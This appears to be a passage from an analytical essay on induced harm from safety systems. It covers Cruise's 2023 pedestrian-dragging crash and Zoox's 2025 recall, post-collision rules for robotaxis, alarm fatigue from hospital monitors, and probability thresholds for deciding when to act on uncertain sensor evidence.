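All of this concerns ordinary driving, because the first impact did not result from a protective action. The dragging did result from one, so it was induced harm. Koopman has no doubt that it made the woman's injuries much worse. California's DMV said more cautiously that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

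### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise's software located an impact using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. In the last moments, the car was so close to the woman that its lidar sensors could detect only her leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side impact.

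The software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so the car was supposed to respond by pulling over into the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact.

The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor rather than a leading cause, but with a correct map the car might well have stayed still even though it had misjudged the impact.

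The first premise was false because the software got the location of the impact wrong, and that error hid the fact that the second was false too. The third would have been doubtful even with nobody under the car, because the car had already reached the lane it was trying to get to, so moving would have achieved little.

Recognising the woman as a pedestrian would have made no difference, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The rule therefore let the car drive off even though it might have just hit somebody. Koopman calls this a poor approach to safety, and it seems hard to defend, because a person hit by the side of a car can easily fall beside or under the wheels.

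### Evidence that should have changed the belief

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, which was too short for the software to usefully reassess the scene, and the decision to pull over evidently came before the stop. But the software already had several signs that its model of the scene might be wrong.

The most telling clue was that the software lost track of the pedestrian. Another car had just hit her a few feet away, so she had to be nearby, and her disappearance should have made the software more cautious. Koopman describes the car as behaving as though it had forgotten her. The left front wheel had also run over something a quarter of a second after the impact, which set off the anti-lock brakes. A pothole or a wet patch can do the same, so that signal means little by itself, but it is important when the car has just hit an unidentified object where a pedestrian has gone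 missing.

The left-side wide-angle camera also captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

There was more evidence after the car restarted. At 3.8 seconds, traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and the software treated this as a fault in the car. Exponent describes the software's response as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that this fallback slows the car gradually, which fits the three seconds it took to stop from no more than 7.7 mph.

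The wheel-speed check probably saved her from worse harm, because the car might otherwise have driven up to 100 feet while searching for a place to stop. But the car stopped because of a problem with its wheels, and the software never detected that a person was underneath.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The crash was therefore a design failure. The parts worked as intended, but the design had no step for finding out where the pedestrian had gone.

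In meetings the next day, Cruise tried to show officials a video that included the dragging but did not point it out, and connection problems may have kept some of them from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel later blamed poor leadership and judgement but found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead.

### Recall 23E086

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. The company said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

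It did not explain how the new version achieved this. The update may have made the software better at locating a person low on the ground in front of the car, or it may have made the car stay put after more kinds of collisions. The second fix would be more dependable because it would also work when the sensors failed in some new way, but it would leave more cars standing in traffic.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in five million miles was between about 5% and 39%, so the crash was unlikely but not extremely unlikely.

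The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until its cars could better detect people underneath or nearby. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". That was true for a fleet of Cruise's size, but the same fault would have produced between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had logged by June 2026.

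NHTSA had opened an investigation, PE23018, into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. The agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused an injury. It closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's shutdown. Cruise had installed the fix on its supervised test cars but never resumed its driverless service, so there is no record of how well the fix worked without a human supervisor in the car.

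### The Zoox scooter case

On 8 May 2025 an electric scooter ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell to the ground right next to it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that the robotaxi, which had been stopped, then started to move. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Earlier accounts differ slightly. Singh reported for Reuters that, according to a Zoox statement, the scooter had hit the car during a low-speed turn and the car had kept turning before it stopped. Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis* adds that the car had braked to give way to other traffic. The accounts are compatible if the car had paused partway through its turn.

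The fault affected cars that were stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph). In rare cases, the software could stop detecting a person lying at certain spots right beside the car, and the car could then drive away.

Zoox argued that this risk did not exist at higher speeds. One reason it gave was that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. This is only partly reassuring, because an alert does not keep the car from moving. On 8 May the car moved after an impact, and Zoox did not disclose whether the impact detector had triggered.

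The Zoox was apparently continuing its trip rather than clearing the lane, so abolishing the pull-over rule would not have helped the rider. In both cases, the software lost track of a person who was low to the ground and very close to the car, and then treated the space as empty.

Zoox paused its driverless cars to investigate and had new software on all 270 affected vehicles by 21 May. According to Singh, the update tracks nearby pedestrians better and prevents the car from moving when someone is close. Cruise kept its driverless fleet running for three weeks after a far more serious crash. Zoox's response was better, since neither company could have known at first how often its fault would recur.

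### Should a robotaxi ever move after contact?

NBC Miami noted in its coverage of the Zoox case that a robotaxi that keeps moving after contact with someone nearby risks causing further harm. The simplest remedy would be a rule that the car must never move after contact. This rule would have kept both cars still, and the software would only have to detect a collision, without working out what the car hit.

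The rule fails at a railway crossing. American crossing signals must give at least 20 seconds' warning, and a train often cannot stop in that time. The car should get off the tracks even if somebody may be underneath, because the train would otherwise hit both the car and the person.

A fire is usually a weak reason to move the robotaxi, because passengers can usually get out, which is better than riding in a burning car. Moving makes sense if another vehicle is burning beside it and a passenger cannot leave. If a person is trapped under a burning robotaxi, the software has no good option, and the person's best hope is that people nearby can put out the fire or lift the car.

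The most common exception would be for fast roads, where staying put can be as dangerous as it was on US 101. Few people walk on freeways, so after a collision with another car, there is probably nobody under the robotaxi, and it should move to the shoulder if it can. It should move promptly, because people often get out of their vehicles after a crash. But if the robotaxi has hit a motorcycle, the rider may be underneath. A freeway exception therefore requires the software to identify what the robotaxi hit, which the "never move" rule was meant to avoid.

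If a slap on the bonnet counted as a collision, anyone could immobilise a robotaxi by touching it, including someone threatening the passenger.

AVSC (2025), an industry best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, aims to limit both further injuries and secondary crashes. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) sets a stricter test, under which a company must show that its actions just after a collision will not endanger or injure anyone. No company could meet that test on a freeway, where staying and moving both endanger somebody. Evidence that the car takes the less dangerous option would be more useful.

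### Asking a person first

Koopman recommends that a robotaxi stay still after a crash until there is no ambiguity about the position of every pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person nearby, including anyone who may be under the car. He also recommends that it wait briefly for remote assistance, even under public pressure to keep roads clear. He suspects that such pressure influenced Cruise's design, because the company had faced intense criticism for cars that froze and blocked traffic.

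The first recommendation is very demanding if taken literally, because someone would have to go and look whenever the sensors cannot see under the car. Cruise's field staff took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the scene. A wait that long is reasonable on a city street when the car may have hit a person, since an ambulance will be needed there anyway, but it would be dangerous in a freeway lane.

A short wait for remote staff carries much less risk. In the earlier example of a car stopped in a city lane, a ten-second wait would carry about a 1 in 18,000 chance of a crash. The same wait on a freeway would carry about a 1 in 200 chance, if 1,800 vehicles an hour used the lane and one driver in 1,000 failed to avoid the car.

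Waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is under or beside the car exceeds these figures, if driving over a person is about as bad as one of those crashes and the remote staff would reliably notice the person. On a city street, the chance would be high enough after almost any unexplained impact with something other than a vehicle, but the answer is less clear on a freeway, where the object is more likely to be debris.

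A ten-second wait would probably have been enough in San Francisco, because Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it started moving again. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the remote staff to confirm this.

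Remote approval may come far too late in a citywide emergency, as Waymo's backlog during the blackout showed, and a crash can damage the cameras or data link it relies on. The remote staff also see the scene through the car's own sensors, so they share its blind spots.

People can misjudge a crash even after seeing it. About 20 minutes after the impact, Cruise's incident team labelled the crash minor, and Koopman reports that the label was based on information from remote assistance. If the car had asked its remote staff whether the collision was minor, they might have approved the pullover. It would be safer to ask them whether they can account for everyone who was near the car, and to show them the seconds before the impact along with the live view.

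The car also needs a default for when nobody answers its request. It should stay where it is on most city streets but move off a railway crossing, so the software has to take the location into account before sending the request.

One proposed clarification to the guidance for the UN's new rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would confirm that the rules allow an exception for cars that need to move after a collision before anyone can verify the state of their driving system. Verifying the driving system is sensible, but it would probably not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because Exponent found nothing wrong with the car. Checking for people around and under the car would address the danger more directly.

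A British proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require cars to respond to instructions from police and other officials, such as "stop after collision" or "move out of way". Companies could comply through remote staff or by letting the officer drive. The requirement would help once officials were on the scene. In San Francisco, emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

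## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

A hospital's bedside monitors can sound an alarm but cannot treat anyone, so whether they protect a patient depends mostly on how the staff respond. They always need someone to respond promptly, as a robotaxi does when it requests permission from remote staff to move. An implanted defibrillator, by contrast, can hurt a patient directly by delivering a needless shock.

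Monitors track heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or a rhythm looks dangerous. The term alarm fatigue suggests that staff respond late because they are tired of alarms. This is hard to demonstrate because an observer would see the same delay if another patient needed the nurse's attention or if the alarm could wait.

### False alarms and true alarms that need no response

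A non-actionable alarm may be false, as when a patient brushing their teeth sets off an alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm, or true but unimportant, as when a crying child's heart rate goes slightly over the limit.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured actionable and nonactionable alarms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room, and reviewers classified the alarms using the video and the monitor's data. An alarm counted as actionable if it was true and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation.

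| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about the patient's condition | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| False | 24% | 61% |
| True but non-actionable | 63% | 38% |
| Actionable | 13% | 1% |

Even if better sensors removed every false alarm, the actionable share would rise only from 13% to 17% in intensive care and from 1% to less than 3% on the ward, because most true alarms are not actionable. Heart rate alarms are the clearest example. In intensive care, 95% of them were true but only 1% were actionable, and on the ward none of the 266 were actionable.

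These percentages may not apply to a typical patient, because the researchers first approached nurses whose patients had the highest alarm rates.

### Why monitors sound so often

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. Their records show several causes of alarm fatigue.

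Hospitals often leave the same alarm limits in place for every patient. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, while the hospital's default upper limit was 130. The high rate and the irregular rhythm together set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but did neither.

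Movement also causes false alarms by disturbing the electrical signal from the heart. Regular movements such as toothbrushing can look like ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The monitor often collects enough data to distinguish a false alarm from a real one. Blood pressure falls sharply in a real cardiac arrest, so a normal pressure trace is strong evidence that the alarm is false. The electrodes also provide seven views of the heart's electrical activity, called leads, and movement may not disturb all of them. Drew and colleagues could see heartbeats in at least one lead in 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart. The monitors raised these alarms because their software did not use all seven leads.

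Some alarms remain in use although doctors no longer give the treatment they were designed for. In the 1960s doctors thought that extra heartbeats called premature ventricular contractions led to fatal rhythms, so manufacturers built alarms to find patients who needed drugs to suppress them. In 1989 a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors changed their practice, but the monitors in San Francisco still generated 854,901 of these alarms in a month, although the hospital had silenced them.

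Manufacturers also have an incentive to prefer false alarms to missed emergencies. If a monitor fails to report a cardiac arrest, the family may sue its maker, whereas staff and patients bear nearly all the burden of a false alarm. The makers' choices fit this incentive. Under an American standard, monitors must ignore electrical waves smaller than 0.15 millivolts, because small waves can continue after the heart has stopped pumping and a monitor could mistake them for heartbeats. Drew and colleagues report that makers choose a higher cut-off, such as 0.5 millivolts. This makes the monitor even less likely to miss a stopped heart, but a patient with weak signals can then set off one false alarm after another.

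*The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* (Sinno, Shay and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a similar fear has kept hospitals from adopting software that filters alarms. The software might suppress an alarm that would have saved a life, and the hospital could face legal consequences.

### How many alarms there are

The San Francisco units had 77 beds and produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days, or nearly one a second. About 85% were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 were audible, or 187 per patient per day.

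The researchers checked 12,671 alarms of six serious types and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with weak signals in most leads accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were also false, so that patient alone does not explain the high rate.

Of the monitors' 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were true, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the remaining 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three who had asked not to be resuscitated or had a do-not-resuscitate order. A nurse who ignored every alarm for this rhythm would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed all six patients.

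Other researchers have since counted alarms elsewhere. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, studied a transplant and cardiac unit in the southwestern United States. Sinno and colleagues used records from Berlin. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, used records from Sweden.

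| Setting | Period | Alarms per day | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five intensive care units, San Francisco | March 2013 | 187 per patient | All audible monitor alarms |
| One intensive care unit, southwestern US | 2014 | 88 per patient | Selected heart, blood pressure and oxygen alarms |
| Eight intensive care units, Berlin | 2019–2021 | Median of 119 per patient | Alarms about the patient's condition |
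| Three emergency departments, Sweden | October–November 2023 | Medians of 11 to 15 per monitor, plus 34 to 89 technical alarms | All monitor alarms |

The counts cover different kinds of alarm, so they cannot show whether alarms have become less frequent since 2013. The number of alarms varies widely between patients. In Berlin, the highest count for one patient in one day was 9,438, or about one alarm every nine seconds. In Sweden, about 86% of the 396,011 alarms were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a proper reading, for example because an electrode had come loose.

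The problem also occurs outside rich countries. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

A low alarm count can also be a bad sign. Bridi, Louro and Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, observed five beds in a Brazilian coronary unit for 40 hours in 2012 and counted 426 alarms from monitors, pumps and other machines, or about two per bed per hour. The count was low partly because many alarms were off. The monitors tracked every patient's heart rhythm, but the rhythm alarm was on for only 10 of the 49 patients observed by day and 18 of the 39 observed at night. This reduced noise but left patients less protected, as when drivers disable a car's safety features.

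### Explanations for slow responses

People may respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are genuine. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, cite research suggesting that if nurses think 10% of alarms are genuine, they respond to about 10%. If they could not tell which were genuine, they would respond to only about one real emergency in ten.

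Overload is a simpler explanation. At the San Francisco rate, a nurse with two patients would hear 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about one every four minutes. If each took a minute to handle, together they would take more than three hours. The nurse would fall behind at busy times even if every alarm were genuine.

A slow response may also be sensible triage. A nurse who has just turned a patient over knows why the monitor is sounding, and finishing an injection next door may matter more than checking a slightly high heart rate.

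Unclear responsibility may add to the delay. In the Swedish emergency departments, nobody was assigned to watch the central screens. One physician told Johansson and colleagues that when the nurse is away, others may not react because they assume the alarm is somebody else's problem.

The right remedy depends on why nurses ignore alarms. More reliable alarms would help if nurses have stopped trusting them, and extra staff would help if nurses are overloaded. Neither would help much if nurses are already ignoring only the alarms that can wait.

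Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, provide a rough test of the idea that nurses respond to more alarms when alarms are more reliable. They observed an Iranian intensive care unit before and after training its nurses to manage alarms. The share of alarms that were true rose from 20% to 51%, but the share that received an effective response rose only from 39% to 47%. The increase in responses fits the idea, but its small size suggests that reliability is probably only part of what determines how nurses respond. The second round of observation began about two weeks after the training, so the nurses may also have needed longer to notice that alarms had become more reliable.

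### Measured response times

Surveys are a poor guide to how staff behave. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the 39 nurses of the transplant and cardiac unit. Of these, 95% said that nuisance alarms were frequent, yet 49% also agreed that nearly all alarms were actionable. 98% said that nuisance alarms lead caregivers to turn alarms off inappropriately. But *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023) asked 400 Polish nurses about their own habits, and only 9.5% said that they always or usually turned alarms down at the start of a shift. Nurses may be more willing to report such habits in others than in themselves.

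The Philadelphia researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours in 2012 and 2013. For each potentially serious alarm that sounded with no clinician in the room, they recorded how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
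|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time increased tenfold from the lowest group to the highest. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. In the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for the whole range of times, the typical ward response was 7.7 minutes in the lowest group and 15.6 minutes in the highest.

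These results are good evidence that nurses respond more slowly after many needless alarms, but they do not establish why. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. The groups with 80 or more recent alarms included only 27 responses in intensive care and 58 on the ward. Any visit counted as a response, so some of the longest times may come from cases where the nurse did not react to the alarm but came back later for another reason.

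The text messages nurses received are evidence against the idea that they were triaging alarms sensibly. When nurses were away from the bedside, the message gave the room number and the word "monitor", but not the type of alarm. They could use what they knew about the child, but they couldn't tell from the message whether the alarm was minor or dangerous.

Bonafide led a larger study, published in 2017, with 38 nurses and 100 children. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that the cameras captured 11,745 alarms, of which the researchers deemed 50 critical. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports an average of more than ten minutes for all alarms. This difference is the strongest evidence that nurses triage well,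 though a few of the 50 responses could still have been dangerously slow.

There is also evidence for the other explanations. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster when they had only one patient or were early in their shift, as one would expect if overload and tiredness matter. They were also faster if they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. This fits the idea that trust follows experience, but it would also be sensible to watch a child more closely after an emergency. Nurses with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues, perhaps because they had not yet learned to distrust the monitors or were less confident about which alarms could wait.

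In the Swedish data, staff seemed to triage alarms, confirming the most severe after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. According to the researchers' model, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. But staff can confirm an alarm by pressing a button, without assessing the patient. The slower times for less severe alarms are also hard to interpret, because those alarms stopped by themselves if the patient's readings returned to normal, after which staff had little reason to hurry.

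Together, the studies suggest that nurses usually still respond promptly to the most urgent alarms despite the noise and let the others wait. This works well as long as the monitor ranks alarms correctly. The patients most at risk are probably those who worsen gradually, because their monitors may give only low-priority alarms that staff have learned to leave for later.

### Deaths linked to alarms

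A case reported in the press in 2010 seems to fit this pattern. A patient at a prestigious American medical centre had a cardiac arrest after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators, who concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

The most often cited figures come from the Joint Commission, the main organisation that accredits American hospitals. According to Sinno and colleagues, it reported 98 alarm-related incidents between 2009 and 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Bridi and colleagues cite a much larger number from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which received 566 reports of deaths related to monitor alarms from 2005 to 2008. That is about 140 a year, compared with about 20 in the Joint Commission's figures. Although the periods differ, deaths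 are unlikely to have fallen that much so quickly, so the gap more likely reflects differences in what hospitals and manufacturers report to each body.

These reports show that patients have died after alarms went unanswered or while alarms that should have sounded were off. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Hospitals also have much less reason to report a missed alarm that did no harm, so the 82% death rate among the cases reported to the Joint Commission can't be applied to all alarm failures.

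The totals also include deaths with causes other than alarm fatigue. Yousefinya and colleagues cite an FDA survey of 73 alarm-related deaths over four months in 2010, which attributed only 33 to patient monitors. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who died of breathing problems after staff turned the alarms off following an operation and did not turn them back on. Months of needless alarms may have made that mistake more likely, but it could equally have been an ordinary lapse.

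Such deaths are debatable cases of induced harm. If the hospital in the 2010 case had used no monitors, nobody would have heard an alarm for a low heart rate either, so compared with having no monitor, the monitor failed to prevent the death but did not cause it. Compared with a monitor that sounded only for serious problems, however, its needless alarms may well have caused the death. Monitors can also do harm by making staff feel safe checking on patients less often. Bridi and colleagues warn of this false sense of security on wards where staff have switched alarms off.

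### What reduces alarms

The easiest way to reduce alarms is to switch off the ones that never matter. Drew and colleagues examined 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a fairly slow heart rhythm, and found that 95% were false and none accompanied a cardiac arrest. Guidelines recommend no treatment even when the rhythm is real. The hospital was clearly right to silence these alarms, but they made up only about 1% of its audible alarms.

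Sowan and colleagues tested a broader change in July 2014. Their unit disabled ten kinds of alarm, adjusted several limits and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. More than 90% of the drop came from the disabled alarms. Oxygen alarms rose slightly, even though the monitors now averaged readings over ten seconds to smooth out brief dips.

The reduction in alarms barely changed nurses' opinions. Of the 24 who completed surveys before and after, no more than six changed their minds on any question, and the researchers had decided in advance that fewer than eight would not be a meaningful change. If trust depends on how often an alarm turns out to be right, removing a third of the alarms may be too little to restore it. For example, if five of the original 88 daily alarms needed a response, five of the remaining 59 would, and more than nine in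 ten would still be needless.

Many alarms end by themselves, so a monitor that waits briefly before sounding will skip them. Drew and colleagues cite a calculation that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%. In the Kenyan unit, a 30-second delay would have prevented about 87% of alarms.

The right alarm delay depends on how fast the danger develops. Drew and colleagues calculated that a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. A 30-second delay would have removed 93% and matched the treatment guideline exactly. But every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest, and staff would have lost half a minute in each. A brief dip in oxygen is much less urgent, so a longer delay is easier to justify.

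Electrodes that dry out or come loose cause false alarms, and several safety programmes recommend replacing them every day. Yousefinya and colleagues cite a study in which daily replacement cut alarms per bed by 47% in one unit and 44% in another, but did not reduce high-priority alarms. A possible reason is that many false alarms have other causes. In the San Francisco data, only 9% of false rhythm alarms coincided with a poor signal, and new electrodes cannot prevent false alarms caused by patient movement or by a monitor failing to use its cleanest lead.

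An Iranian training programme consisted of six four-hour workshops on skills such as adjusting alarm limits and preparing skin for electrodes. Observers counted 552 false alarms in 100 hours before the training and 255 in 100 hours after it. The share of alarms that nurses responded to rose from 43% to 62%.

Without a comparison unit, it is hard to tell how much the training achieved. True alarms rose from 142 to 267, which better alarm management would not explain. The patients may have been sicker during the second period, or the staff may have switched on alarms that had been off. The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245 because there were fewer alarms altogether. After the workshops, 86% of alarms still came from monitors that nobody had adjusted for the patient.

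Fernandes and colleagues designed software that estimates the probability that an alarm is false. It uses the sensor's battery level, the age of the electrodes, and whether the patient has moved to another place or changed position in bed. The software attaches the estimate to the notification without suppressing any alarms, and the nurse decides what to do.

Keeping the alarm avoids the worst outcome, which is silencing the alarm for a real emergency, but a label can still mislead. A fall out of bed changes a patient's position, so the software would rate the alarm as more likely to be false when the patient may be in trouble. The researchers gave all four factors equal weight. They tested the software on four simulated patients, so its effect on real nurses and patients is unknown. More sophisticated machine-learning filters have done well on recorded data, but Sinno and colleagues wrote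 in 2022 that most such proposals had not reached routine care.

Monitors could also help staff choose better limits. Drew and colleagues propose that when a patient's heart rate stays just above the limit, the monitor should display the average and prompt staff to decide whether to raise the limit. After treatment lowered the rate, it would offer to restore the default. This would have spared the patient with 211 alarms an hour and their nurses most of that noise. One more interruption is worth adding to prevent thousands of alarms. The main risk is that a busy nurse might accept a higher limit for a patient whose heart is racing because of an undiagnosed problem.

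### Do patients benefit?

None of these studies shows that fewer patients died or came to harm. That is weak evidence against the changes, because deaths linked to alarms are too rare for a single hospital to measure a drop. If the FDA's 140 or so reports a year were spread evenly over the roughly 6,000 US hospitals, each hospital would have one about every 43 years. Even if the true number were ten times higher, each would average one death about every four years, so a study lasting a few months could not detect a decrease.

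Researchers therefore count alarms or measure response times instead. Response time is the better measure, because a hospital can always reduce the number of alarms by switching them off, as the Brazilian unit had done. The most useful figure would be the time staff take to reach patients who need help, but that is difficult to collect because critical alarms are rare. The larger Philadelphia study found only 50 in more than 500 hours of video.

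The case for quieter monitors also rests on the strain that alarms put on nurses and patients. Bråberg and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of intensive care nurses and found reports of headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and difficulty finishing tasks. In one study, 75% of nurses said that alarms made them more physically exhausted. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the review accepted studies regardless of quality and much of the evidence is self-reported. The noise also wakes and frightens patients. An alarm that never leads to treatment adds to these harms without any benefit, so it is worth removing even if no death is ever traced to it.

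### The accreditation rule

In 2014 the Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal (NPSG.06.01.01) for the hospitals it accredits. Hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority by July of that year. According to The Hospitalist, they had until January 2016 to start using strategies for managing alarms.

The goal made hospitals responsible, and they can change alarm limits, switch off useless alarms and decide who responds. It could not make manufacturers use every lead or lower the cut-off at which a monitor recognises a heartbeat. A hospital's strategy also may not work. The unit Sowan and colleagues studied changed its settings and retrained its staff in the year the goal took effect, and each patient still set off an alarm about every 24 minutes.

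## Acting at once or checking first

A hospital monitor can often wait 15 seconds before sounding an alarm, because many brief dips in oxygen correct themselves. A car on a motorway covers about 450 metres in that time. Checking first reduces false positives in both cases, but the delay is far more dangerous on the motorway.

### How likely the danger must be

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm of acting needlessly, and *B* the net harm averted by acting when the danger is real. On average, acting averts *pB* and causes (1 − *p*)*F*. It is better than doing nothing when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

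act if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*).

If a needless emergency stop does one unit of harm and a justified one averts 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

*F* and *B* both depend on the situation. A needless stop on an empty road harms almost nobody, so the threshold there is close to zero. With a motorcyclist close behind, *F* might be ten times larger, which would raise the threshold to 17%. *B* is smaller when braking may not work, and if braking averted only half as much harm, the threshold would be about 4%. A car that uses the same threshold everywhere will therefore brake too readily in dense traffic, too reluctantly on an empty road, or both.

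Because real obstacles are rare, even a 2% threshold can be hard to reach. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't. In the example, the car should brake once the odds reach 1 to 50. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is when the danger is real than when it isn't.

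Suppose an obstacle is present in 1 of every 100,000 checks. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, so the car should brake only if the evidence favours danger by about 2,000 to 1. A sensor that detects 99% of obstacles and reports a nonexistent one in 1% of harmless scenes provides evidence of only 99 to 1. A car that braked on a single one of its reports would make about a thousand needless stops for every justified one.

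### What a few more readings are worth

Weak evidence can add up. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test, a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The tester multiplies the odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio of each new reading. If the odds rise above an upper limit, the tester accepts that the danger is real, and if they fall below a lower limit, the tester dismisses it. Between the limits, the tester takes another reading. On average, this test needs fewer readings than any other with the same error rates.

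Suppose a car takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, and each reading that shows the obstacle multiplies the odds by 10. Three readings multiply them by 1,000, which is too little, but four multiply them by 10,000, which is more than enough. The car therefore needs 0.4 seconds.

A car braking from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² stops in 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres. The table shows how waiting affects a car that first detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead and one that first detects it at 56 metres.

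| Readings | Time waited | Chance the obstacle is real | Impact speed, seen at 100 m | Impact speed, seen at 56 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0.001% | No impact | No impact |
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.01% | No impact | 7 m/s |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.1% | No impact | 10 m/s |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 1% | No impact | 12 m/s |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 9% | No impact | 14 m/s |

When the obstacle is 100 metres away, the car travels 12 metres while it checks and still has 88 metres in which to stop. It could wait more than a second longer without hitting anything, so braking hard on the first reading would be a mistake.

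For the obstacle at 56 metres, the same wait leads to an impact at about 14 m/s (31 mph). The first tenth of a second of delay adds the most to the impact speed, 7 m/s. A braking car loses more speed in each metre as it slows down, and the delay takes away the final metres of braking.

Under the threshold rule, the second car must not brake after just one reading, because the chance that the obstacle is real is still only one in 10,000. Waiting avoids thousands of needless emergency stops, but it makes the crash worse in the rare case where the obstacle is real.

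A better sensor would reduce this trade-off. If each reading multiplied the odds by 50, two readings would be enough, and the car would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s instead of 14. Driving a little more slowly would help even more, because at 27 m/s (60 mph) the car could take all four readings and still stop within 56 metres. Milder actions, such as easing off the accelerator after the first reading, can also give the car some of the extra time it needs to check.

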